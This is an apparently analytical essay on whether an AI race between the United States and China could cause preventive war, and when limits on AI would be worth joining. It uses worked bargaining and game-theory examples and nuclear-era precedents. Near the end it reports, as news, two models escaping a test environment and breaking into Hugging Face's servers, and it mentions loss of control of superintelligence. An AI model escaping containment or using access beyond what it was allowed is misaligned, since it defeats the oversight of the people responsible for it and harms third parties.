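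If war is more destructive and costs 0.4 a year, it is worth only (0.5 − 0.4) × 10 = 1 to the follower, the same as the best possible peace. At any higher cost, the follower does better to accept that peace. Nuclear retaliation could easily cost more than that. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, explain that a follower might still attack if it hoped to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and to destroy just enough of the leader's AI infrastructure to wipe out the lead. Suppose a limited war costs 0.2 a year and a large nuclear exchange costs 2, twice the value of everything in dispute. The average cost stays below 0.4 only if the chance of escalation is less than about 11%.

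The speed of the shift also affects whether the leader can prevent war. Suppose the follower's chance of winning falls by five percentage points a year, from 50% to 20% after six years, when war is no longer worth anything to it. The leader can prevent war by conceding 0.75 in the first year, 0.70 in the second, and so on, down to 0.50 in the sixth. Together these concessions are worth 3 to the follower, as much as fighting at once. The leader has to keep making them because the follower can still threaten war each year. But if the follower expects its chance of winning to drop from 50% to below about 42% in a single year, even conceding everything for that year would not prevent war.

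Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war. Let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and *d* the share of the prize that a war destroys. If governments care enough about the future, the declining state fights when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war would destroy 20% of the prize, a shift in power of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause it. If war would destroy half of the prize or more, no shift is large enough. Powell also described a separate motive for attacking, which is that deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A race could also create that motive if keeping up became more expensive every year.

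So far the follower has been certain that the shift will come. Suppose instead that it has a probability *q*, and that if it does not come the follower can keep 0.3 a year from the second year onwards, the same as it expects from war. That income is worth 2.7 today, so waiting is worth

1 + 2.7 × (1 − *q*).

This is less than 3, the value of war, only when *q* is more than about 26%. A follower that gains more from peace will accept more danger. If it could keep 0.5 a year, the threshold would rise to about 56%.

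*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things America's rivals may be unsure of: whether AI can bring military supremacy at all, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy them. They would be destroyed only if all three are true. If a government gives each a 60% probability, assuming the previous ones hold, it puts the chance of being destroyed at 22%, below the 26% threshold for attacking. At 65% each, the chance rises to 27% and the government attacks. Modest changes in these estimates could therefore lead a government to start a war.

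Restraint would change some of these quantities much more than others.

| Quantity | In the example | What limits on AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the shift | War if above 26% | Lower it, if the follower trusts the checks |
| Size of the loss | Everything | Reduce it, by stopping development before supremacy is within reach |
| Speed of the shift | One year | Spread it over several years, so that concessions can keep up |
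| What the follower keeps if no shift comes | 0.3 a year | Raise it, if members share the benefits of AI |
| Cost of war | 0.2 a year | Little, and perhaps lower it |

The last row poses a problem for advocates of restraint. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes RAND's advice to make an attack harder by spreading AI development over many protected data centres. Carlsmith's idea of a regime with deliberately exposed data centres is nearly the opposite. Such a regime would make the shift less likely, but if it collapsed, the follower could attack more easily than before.

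The leader may want limits for its own safety, even if it expects to win the race. Fearon showed that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting its new strength, because this may avert an attack. European powers once followed a similar custom called compensation, in which a state that had gained territory let its rivals gain some too. The leader has this incentive only if it thinks an attack is a real possibility.

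### The attacks that the United States decided against

The United States twice considered using force to stop a rival from acquiring nuclear weapons. It was still the only country that had them in early 1946, when General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any other country's capacity to make atomic bombs unless it fully trusted that country. Some officials still argued for war after the first Soviet test in August 1949. A year later Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned the idea. Days later the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb plants in a week if ordered to.

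The bargaining model explains much of Truman's caution. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. A military study in 1949 concluded that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in reply. The danger also seemed distant, because in the summer of 1949 the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably arrive in mid-1953. Washington learned that the balance of power was already shifting only after the Soviet Union tested a bomb that August.

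The model leaves out another objection from Truman's advisers, that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant. NSC-68, a strategy paper they completed in April 1950, made this objection and also said that such an attack was unlikely to bring victory. Dwight Eisenhower privately raised the idea of preventive war again in 1953, shortly after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, but his administration's formal policy soon ruled it out.

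John F. Kennedy worried about China's nuclear programme, and in July 1963 he had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on whether Moscow would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials in Washington studied air strikes and sabotage, including raids by commandos from Taiwan. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack, which would only delay the programme. President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed in September that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, though they might reconsider if the two countries were already at war for other reasons. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

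American intelligence on the Chinese programme was poor. In late August, analysts had officially estimated that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. They had also expected a plutonium bomb, but the Chinese used uranium. An attack based on this intelligence might have missed some of the most important plants.

These decisions are only partly reassuring about AI. In both cases the stronger state considered attacking a weaker one that was catching up. The United States expected to keep its own arsenal, so it stood to lose some of its superiority but not its means of defence. A follower in AI could lose the deterrent that protects its independence if the leader achieves supremacy. But the Soviet Union before 1949 and China before its test had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas both leading AI powers have them today. Washington therefore had less to fear from both waiting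 and fighting than a follower in AI would. The cases cannot show which difference matters more.

They are also a tiny sample from one country. Governments do sometimes attack, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Even a much larger sample might not allow reliable forecasts. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

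### How likely war is in an unrestrained race

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict over AI is, and Zachary Burdette and his RAND co-authors at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for such a war and concluded that its probability is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

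In the passages Clark quotes from the later version, the RAND researchers' estimate depends on how large and fast a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The risk of war is highest when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, particularly if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

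Burdette and Demelash also found that a leader would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than a follower would be to attack to prevent one. This makes sense, because a state that already has AGI knows it is possible and may have better weapons. So if a follower stays in the race, it might feel driven to attack as the leader pulls away, and the leader might attack as the follower catches up. The American debates were about the second kind of attack, which RAND considers more likely, and both ended in peace.

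Delaney is more worried. He thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining supremacy, and that commitment problems therefore create a significant risk of war before that happens. Two commenters on his essay questioned the premise. One puts the chance of supremacy below 10%. The other expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, so rivals would see its military uses as more like the spread of computers than the arrival of nuclear weapons. If governments think like these commenters, their estimates will stay well below the 26% threshold in the worked example, and Delaney's logic will not apply to them.

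In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues gave reasons for and against expecting rivals to go to war to stop the leader. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a state might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at between one in three and one in two, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

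The Cuban missile crisis shows that leaders will take enormous risks over a shift in the military balance, but they may first need clear evidence and a specific demand. Kennedy had photographs of missile sites and could demand that the Soviet Union remove them, and the two sides reached a deal that both could verify. A rival's progress in AI can't be photographed in the same way. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher points out that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, and doubts that intelligence on the other side's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The researcher also thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

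The lack of a threshold probably favours peace, because a government can always find a reason to wait another month. But it could also leave a frightened government unsure when it is safe to hold back. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks while they cannot tell how large or near the danger is.

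Some reasons for expecting peace will last longer than others. Nuclear retaliation will deter the follower from attacking for as long as the leader can carry it out. Disbelief in superintelligence is less dependable, since each advance in AI makes it harder to maintain. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can race without a significant risk of war only if its rivals do not understand the stakes, if it can keep its project secret, or if its rivals think they can win the race. They consider secrecy unlikely for a project of this size. Once governments understand the stakes, peace would depend largely on the gap staying small enough that the follower still hopes to win.

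None of these writers gives a percentage for war, so an adviser has to build one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one country pulls clearly ahead within ten years, a 40% chance that its rival then expects to lose its deterrent, and a 15% chance that the rival attacks instead of submitting or trying to catch up. The risk of war is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.15 ≈ 2%.

If all three chances are twice as high, the risk is about 14%. These estimates are guesses and leave out an attack by the leader, but two reasonable advisers could differ this much. With the United States and China less than a year apart in AI, the lower figure seems more accurate. A lead of several years would make the higher one believable.

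Whether the risk of war is 2% or 14% matters a great deal for restraint, because enforcing limits adds its own risk of war. If the original risk is 2%, a regime that adds even 2 percentage points would do more harm than good unless it removes the original risk completely, whereas if it is 14%, a regime could add a few points and still lower the total risk.

### Taiwan

A follower could also try to slow the leader without attacking its homeland. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Blockading Taiwan or damaging its factories could interrupt the supply of chips to American AI companies. China might think this less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation than bombing data centres in Virginia or Texas.

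Taiwan's chip factories also create a commitment problem. Fearon observed that states find it hard to compromise over territory that is a source of military strength. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use the advantage to demand more, and war followed. If China controlled Taiwan's chip industry, it might gain in AI as well as in territory, and the United States could not rely on a Chinese promise to stop there. A concession that might have settled a dispute over the island's status would be harder to make once the island also affected who led in AI.

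However, cutting off the supply of new chips would be a poor way to stop a leader that was months from supremacy, because the chips already in its data centres would keep working. The damage would build up over years as the leader failed to expand and replace its hardware. An attack on Taiwan therefore makes more sense early in a race than at the last minute. New factories elsewhere would gradually make such an attack less useful, which would reduce the danger in the long run. But while they were being built, China might see its opportunity to attack closing.

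Governments could fight over Taiwan even if AI had never existed, so an adviser should count only the risk that an AI race adds. If the chance of a war over the island in the next ten years is 8% without an AI race and 11% with one, limits on AI can lower the risk by at most three percentage points.

### Warning signs

The most important changes would be in what a few leaders believe. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought that getting AGI first would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. An adviser should therefore take notice if a rival's leaders begin to describe AI as a question of national survival, or move decisions about it from economic ministries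 to a small group of military and intelligence officials.

Public statements are weak evidence, because a government that wants concessions can exaggerate its fear. Expensive or risky actions are more convincing. A frightened state might disperse its missile launchers for longer than an exercise requires, keep more submarines at sea, or stockpile chips and fuel as if it expected a blockade. Hackers who enter the control systems of power stations near the largest data centres, and steal nothing, may be preparing to shut the stations down. Many of these steps are also sensible precautions for a state that expects to be attacked, so the leader could easily mistake a defensive move for a threat.

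A follower is less likely to go to war while it hopes to catch up, but it can lose that hope quickly. Any sign that the leader is pulling away, or that the follower is losing access to chips, is therefore a warning of war. Several such signs within one year would be more alarming than the same signs spread over ten. If the leader has also concentrated its most important work in a few large data centres, the follower may believe that a limited attack could succeed.

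Trouble over Taiwan, or any other existing dispute between the two countries, should weigh more heavily in the estimate when these signs are present. In 1914, fear of Russia's growth became most dangerous once a separate crisis had begun, and Lyndon Johnson's advisers said they would reconsider bombing China's nuclear plants if a war started for other reasons. A government that would never start a war over AI alone might still target the leader's data centres once a war had started.

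## Comparing joining with racing for a government that doubts alignment risk

A government that joins a restraint regime gives up its own chance of supremacy in return for protection against its rival's. Joining also changes the government's risk of war. Whether joining is worthwhile depends partly on what the rival does, and two well-known models from game theory lead to different advice.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, and the hare otherwise. To cooperate, the hunters need enough confidence in each other, while players in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the rewards, such as a punishment for betrayal.

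### Carlsmith's game with and without extinction

Carlsmith thinks the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it, and gives the example of two countries that could each build superintelligence. If your own country builds it first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your country leads. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads the world order. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the other two in value.

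If its rival is rushing, a country should therefore rush too, because coming first is safer and more rewarding. If the rival holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so the country may well prefer to hold back too.

Carlsmith does not put a value on each world order, so the values here are illustrative. An order led by one's own country is worth 1, an order led by the rival 0, and one in between 0.6. Extinction is also worth 0, which treats it as no worse than an order led by the rival. The example assumes that two racing countries are equally likely to finish first.

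| What the two countries do | Value with Carlsmith's risks of extinction | Value with no risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Only one's own country races | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both race | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the risk of extinction, the game is a stag hunt, in which the country does best to copy its rival. If the rival holds back, the country gets 0.54 by holding back and 0.50 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 0 by holding back and 0.25 by racing. The case for holding back together becomes much stronger if the country thinks extinction is worse than foreign rule. Doubt about alignment risk turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Without the risk of extinction, racing is better whatever the rival does, although each country would get 0.6 if both held back and only 0.5 if both raced.

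The change is even greater for a strong leader. If it has an 80% chance of winning, it values a race at 0.8, so it would refuse to hold back even if nobody could cheat.

Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, because a country that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race too. He hopes that each side can make cooperation more likely by signalling that it will do its part. Such signals are less useful between governments that doubt alignment risk, because a government with those doubts would see a chance to win unopposed if it were certain its rival would hold back.

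The risk of war can partly replace the risk of extinction as a reason for restraint. Suppose a country that races alone faces a probability *v* that its rival attacks, and that war is worth −3. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *v*) − 3*v* = 1 − 4*v*, which falls below 0.6 once *v* is above 10%. Above that level, each country again does better by holding back as long as the other does. A government that doubts alignment risk therefore has a reason to hold back only if it thinks the race is dangerous in some other way, most obviously because it could lead to war.

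### A worked comparison

A more realistic calculation must allow for unequal countries, races that nobody wins, and limits that sometimes fail. In this hypothetical example, a government values its own supremacy at 1, a lasting balance of power at 0.6, its rival's supremacy at 0 and a great-power war at −3. Valuing the balance above 0.5 means that the government prefers it to an even chance of its own or its rival's supremacy.

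If both countries race and no war breaks out, the leader has a 60% chance of gaining supremacy, a 30% chance of ending in a balance, and a 10% chance of losing to the follower. The race is worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.78

to the leader. For the follower the chances of winning and losing are the other way round, so the race is worth 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28.

Limits preserve the balance unless something goes wrong. Suppose a member that keeps to them faces a 5% chance that its rival secretly gains supremacy and a 2% chance of war from any cause. Joining is then worth

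0.93 × 0.6 − 0.02 × 3 ≈ 0.50

to either country.

| Course | Risk of war | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Both race | 2% | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Both race | 14% | 0.25 | −0.18 |
| Both join and comply | 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The follower gains by joining even if a race carries no risk of war, because it would probably lose the race. The leader would give up a good chance of supremacy, so it gains by joining only if the risk of war is high enough. If *w* is the risk of war in a race, the race is worth 0.78 − 3.78*w* to the leader, which is less than the 0.50 it gets from joining only when *w* is above about 7%. The rough estimates of that risk in the discussion of preventive war ranged from 2% to 14%, on both sides of this threshold.

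The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | The leader gains by joining if the risk of war in a race is above |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| A balance is worth 0.8 | 4% |
| A balance is worth 0.4 | 11% |
| War is worth −10 | 4% |
| War is worth −1 | 14% |
| Limits carry a 5% risk of war | 10% |
| The rival has a 20% chance of secret success | 10% |
| The leader's chances of supremacy, balance and defeat are 80%, 15% and 5% | 10% |
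| The countries are evenly matched (35%, 30% and 35%) | 1% |

The evenly matched case may be closest to the position of the United States and China, which are less than a year apart. A small gap makes war less likely, but it also makes racing less attractive to the leader. At a 2% risk of war, an even race is worth about 0.46, so a country that is slightly ahead still does better by joining. A leader is therefore easiest to persuade while its lead is small. Once it has an 80% chance of winning, it will want limits only if its lead has frightened the rival enough to push the risk of war above 10%.

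The follower's preference for joining is more robust, but it can also reverse. If a race carries no risk of war, the follower loses by joining once the limits carry more than about an 8% risk of war, or once the leader's chance of succeeding in secret exceeds about 41%. It also loses by joining if it values a balance at less than about 0.25. A follower that expects to overtake the leader should use the leader's calculation instead.

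In some cases the follower could compensate the leader for joining. At a 3% risk of war, the leader loses about 0.17 by giving up the race, while the follower gains about 0.32. The follower could offer trade concessions or a larger share of the permitted computing power, worth enough to cover the leader's loss, and still be better off. If the risk is below about 1%, the follower's gain is too small to do this.

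A leader might also refuse to join because it expects the follower to give up. Suppose that if the follower complies with limits while the leader races, the leader has a 70% chance of supremacy and there is a 30% chance of a balance, with a 2% risk of war. This is worth about 0.12 to the follower. If both race, the follower does worse once the risk of war is above 5%, so the follower's threat to race may be a bluff. For the leader to join, it would then have to fear an attack more than competition.

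Secret racing creates the opposite problem, since either country can sign and then cheat. With the same 70% and 30% chances, cheating is worth about 0.80 if nobody finds out and the risk of war stays at 2%, and about 0.30 if the rival finds out and the risk rises to 15%. Honest membership is worth 0.50, so cheating is the better choice unless the chance of getting caught is above about 60%. If members threatened a harsher response that raised the risk of war after exposure to 30%, a 28% chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, but every false alarm would be more dangerous.

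### The Manhattan Trap and the replies to it

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race for supremacy are reasons not to race. They reason that AI would bring supremacy only if it increased military power in a sudden leap, because rivals would keep up with gradual progress or intervene early. But a rival that expects a sudden leap has a strong reason to attack before it happens.

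Better security stops rivals from keeping pace by theft but gives them more reason to use force, so the leader still faces this dilemma. Katzke and Futerman add that better security would probably mean concentrating the project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

Their third danger, after war and loss of control, is the effect of victory at home. Whoever controlled an AI that could defeat foreign armies would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup far more likely. A government can believe this without believing in alignment risk, and the danger may be greater if the AI obeys its controllers perfectly. If American leaders cut the value of their own supremacy from 1 to 0.8 for this reason, the threshold in the worked comparison falls from about 7% to about 4%. An authoritarian government, or officials who expect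 to be in control themselves, might not lower the value at all.

The two authors conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the other state cooperates, cooperating is better when

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

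which is true whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. This is why they think that inspections could be far from perfect and still allow an agreement.

Their payoffs include an alignment risk that the doubting government does not accept, and removing it sharply raises the trust required. In the worked comparison, with a 10% risk of war in a race, mutual limits are worth 0.50 to the leader, a race about 0.40, and complying while the rival races about 0.12. If the leader were certain that the rival would catch it cheating, cheating would be worth 0.30, and the leader would still need to be about 59% confident that the rival would comply. If it could cheat without being caught, no amount of confidence would be enough.

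Katzke and Futerman describe a state that would race. It believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it regards losing control and Chinese supremacy as equally bad, it builds. A government that puts the risk of losing control at zero would build even if it thought there was only a 1% chance that China would do so. Katzke and Futerman answer that a race also brings the risks of war and of tyranny at home. For a government that doubts alignment risk, their whole argument against racing therefore rests on those two risks.

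A confident leader may reply that it expects to control its AI, protect its democracy and win before anyone dares to attack. Some advocates of racing also want an agreement, but only after victory is in sight. Carlsmith quotes Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept because it could no longer hope to win, and would receive a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies gain a lead, use military superiority as a threat and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support the coalition.

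Under these plans, the rival must trust a promise just when it becomes hardest to enforce, which is the commitment problem that leads to preventive war. Aschenbrenner recognises that the last stage of the race would be dangerous, since his deal is partly meant to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. A leader that believes in his plan should still estimate the probability that the rival makes such an attempt before the offer arrives. If that probability is above the leader's threshold, an earlier and less favourable deal is worth more.

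The opposite reply is that nobody will gain supremacy, so limits are unnecessary. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* applies similar reasoning to American controls on the export of advanced chips to China. The controls might make sense if delaying China by a few years let American companies reach superintelligence first and gain a permanent advantage, but less sense if superintelligence is far away. Because recent progress had been modest, the article inferred that superintelligence was far away, but that evidence is now out of date. The reasoning is still sound, and it applies to limits on AI as well as chips.

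Even so, a government that thinks supremacy impossible may have a rival that disagrees. If every race ended in either a balance or a war, a race with a risk of war *w* would be worth 0.6 − 3.6*w*, and limits with a 2% risk of war would be worth about 0.53. The government should join whenever a race carries more risk of war than the limits do. It might find a way to calm its rival that gives up less, but it cannot ignore the rival's fears just because they are mistaken.

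Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want security more than power. A government that wants to dominate its region, or believes that its form of government should prevail everywhere, will value a balance at less than 0.6. Carlsmith takes seriously the worry that restraint could let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones and eventually gain permanent dominance. That worry raises the threshold because it makes a balance less attractive and the rival's secret success more frightening.

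### States without frontier AI

A country with no frontier AI would suffer if one power dominated the world or if two powers fought each other. It therefore gains from limits on the leading powers whether or not it signs the agreement, so it is tempted to free ride by enjoying the benefit while leaving the burden to others.

Suppose limits are worth 0.3 more than a race to such a country, and its own signature raises the regime's chance of surviving by one percentage point. Signing is then worth 0.003 to it. If it could earn more than that by hosting data centres for companies that want to escape the rules, it would stay out. But if forty countries reasoned this way, the regime's chance of surviving would fall by 40 points and each country would lose 0.12. The United States and China have less opportunity to free ride, because the regime would probably collapse if either left.

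Members can discourage free riding by reserving some benefits for signatories, such as access to chips or the best permitted models. Both leading powers already have something to offer. Amodei's plan would reward countries that join the democratic coalition. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over the next five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary from 求是网, the website of the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. These offers could support a common regime, but they could just as easily draw countries into rival camps.

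The interests of these countries also differ. An ally that relies on the United States for protection might prefer American supremacy to a balance with China. It would then want limits mainly to avoid a war on its territory. A neutral country that trades with both powers has more reason to want neither to win. India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons to protect, and each would ask whether the limits also bound the other.

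### Two precedents from the nuclear age

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the clearest case of rivals limiting a technology to preserve the balance between them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it even though nobody in Washington or Moscow thought that interceptors might escape human control. The two governments feared that a country with good missile defences might come to believe it could attack first and shoot down its rival's few surviving missiles, and that the rival would build more missiles to get through. The treaty's preamble stated that limits on defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and make nuclear war less likely.

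When President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed limits on missile defences in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defences save lives and that offensive missiles were the real problem. Five years later the Soviet Union accepted limits on both. The treaty banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 amendment cut this to one site. The treaty also banned the development and testing of interceptor systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, so it restrained future technology as well as existing weapons.

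The United States signed even though it probably had the better technology, which is encouraging for advocates of restraint, but it gave up little. Many American experts doubted that the defences would work against a large attack, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system. The United States closed its only permitted site in 1976, months after it became fully operational. Missile defences also had no civilian use, whereas a country that limits AI may give up medical discoveries and economic growth.

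The Soviet Union later broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. American satellites found it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The treaty survived, and nobody attacked the radar. The worked comparison's 15% risk of war after detection may therefore be too high for a violation that does not immediately threaten the other side's deterrent.

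The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended when the United States, the leading power, lost interest in it. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, saying the country needed defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia was by then much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and could not credibly threaten an expensive arms race. A government that accepts a limit because it fears a rival may abandon the limit once that fear fades.

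The Baruch Plan of 1946 came much earlier in a race, when only one side had the weapon. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would have wide powers of inspection, and no country could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

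Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the ban taking effect, and would discuss controls separately. The Americans refused to give up their bombs in return for a promise they could not check, and the Soviets refused to open their country to inspectors while the United States kept its bombs. At the end of the year the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

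The Soviet Union, as the follower, had reason to refuse Baruch's plan, although the worked comparison seems at first to predict that it should have accepted. Joseph Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and had good reason to expect it to succeed. If a follower has an 80% chance of restoring the balance by racing and a 20% chance of losing, and ignores the risk of war, a race is worth 0.48 to it. It should then accept limits only if it thinks the leader's chance of keeping the advantage under them is below 8%. Under Baruch's timetable, the United States would have kept both its bombs and its knowledge for years while Soviet work stopped, so the chance of a lasting American advantage must have looked much higher than that.

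Baruch and Gromyko may have been negotiating partly for show, and deep mistrust would have made any agreement difficult, but timing was also a real problem. Rivals who are roughly equal can stop on the same day, as the United States and the Soviet Union nearly did in 1972. When one side is well ahead, a simultaneous stop preserves its lead, and any other order requires one side to take the first risk.

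### What Washington and Beijing say

American leaders mostly describe AI as a race their country has to win. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Both remarks come from Reuters reports and are repeated in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper.

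Johnson and Bessent spoke after Amodei had called in a letter for AI companies to slow progress for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed the call. In the letter, Amodei also urged the United States to tighten controls on chip exports to China and to act against Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down as well.

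The Chinese commentators whom Qi interviewed see both American positions as ways to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. According to the article, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index measured a performance gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models.

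None of these commentators speaks for the government, whose own statement was milder. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the American calls by warning that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper AI governance. The words Qi quotes from him do not accuse the United States of containment. But the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

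The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei's proposals would slow both countries but restrict only China's supply of chips. China, as the follower, would not get the lasting balance that makes limits worth 0.50 in the worked comparison. China also resembles the Soviet Union of 1946 in that its leaders, if they believe they are about to catch up, will see a freeze as the loss of a balance they could have won for themselves. An offer that let China draw level under a common ceiling would be harder for Beijing to dismiss as containment, but Washington would find it much more difficult to make.

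Chinese leaders say they want both speed and safety. On 17 July Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that AI should be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. The commentary from 求是网 explained that AI needs speed to avoid stagnation and stability to avoid recklessness, and that artificial barriers to technology only widen gaps and add to the risks. China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), an opinion article published after the American calls to slow down, likewise held that the question is how to develop and govern AI effectively, not whether to.

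Chinese officials often emphasise domestic dangers from AI. On 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay listing six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column in the Straits Times, suggests that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. A government with that fear may want strict control over AI at home without wanting to limit AI's capabilities.

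Beijing does not dismiss alignment risk either. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (“Who should take the blame if AI escapes control?”), 钟 (2026) blamed the incident on American neglect of safety. 钟 wrote that loss of control is increasingly recognised as a real danger, but rejected any suggestion that countries should refuse to develop AI. 钟 also opposed countries that put their own security above that of others. That last point comes close to the strategic case for limits, although 钟 directs it against restrictions on technology.

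On 16 November *Qiushi* itself went further, warning that an "intelligence explosion" might leave AI with goals that conflict with what people expect of it, and that this could endanger humanity's survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, says no Chinese outlet of comparable authority had put the danger so strongly. However, the article does not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Four days later, just after meeting Xi, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not make clear whether these would limit its capabilities.

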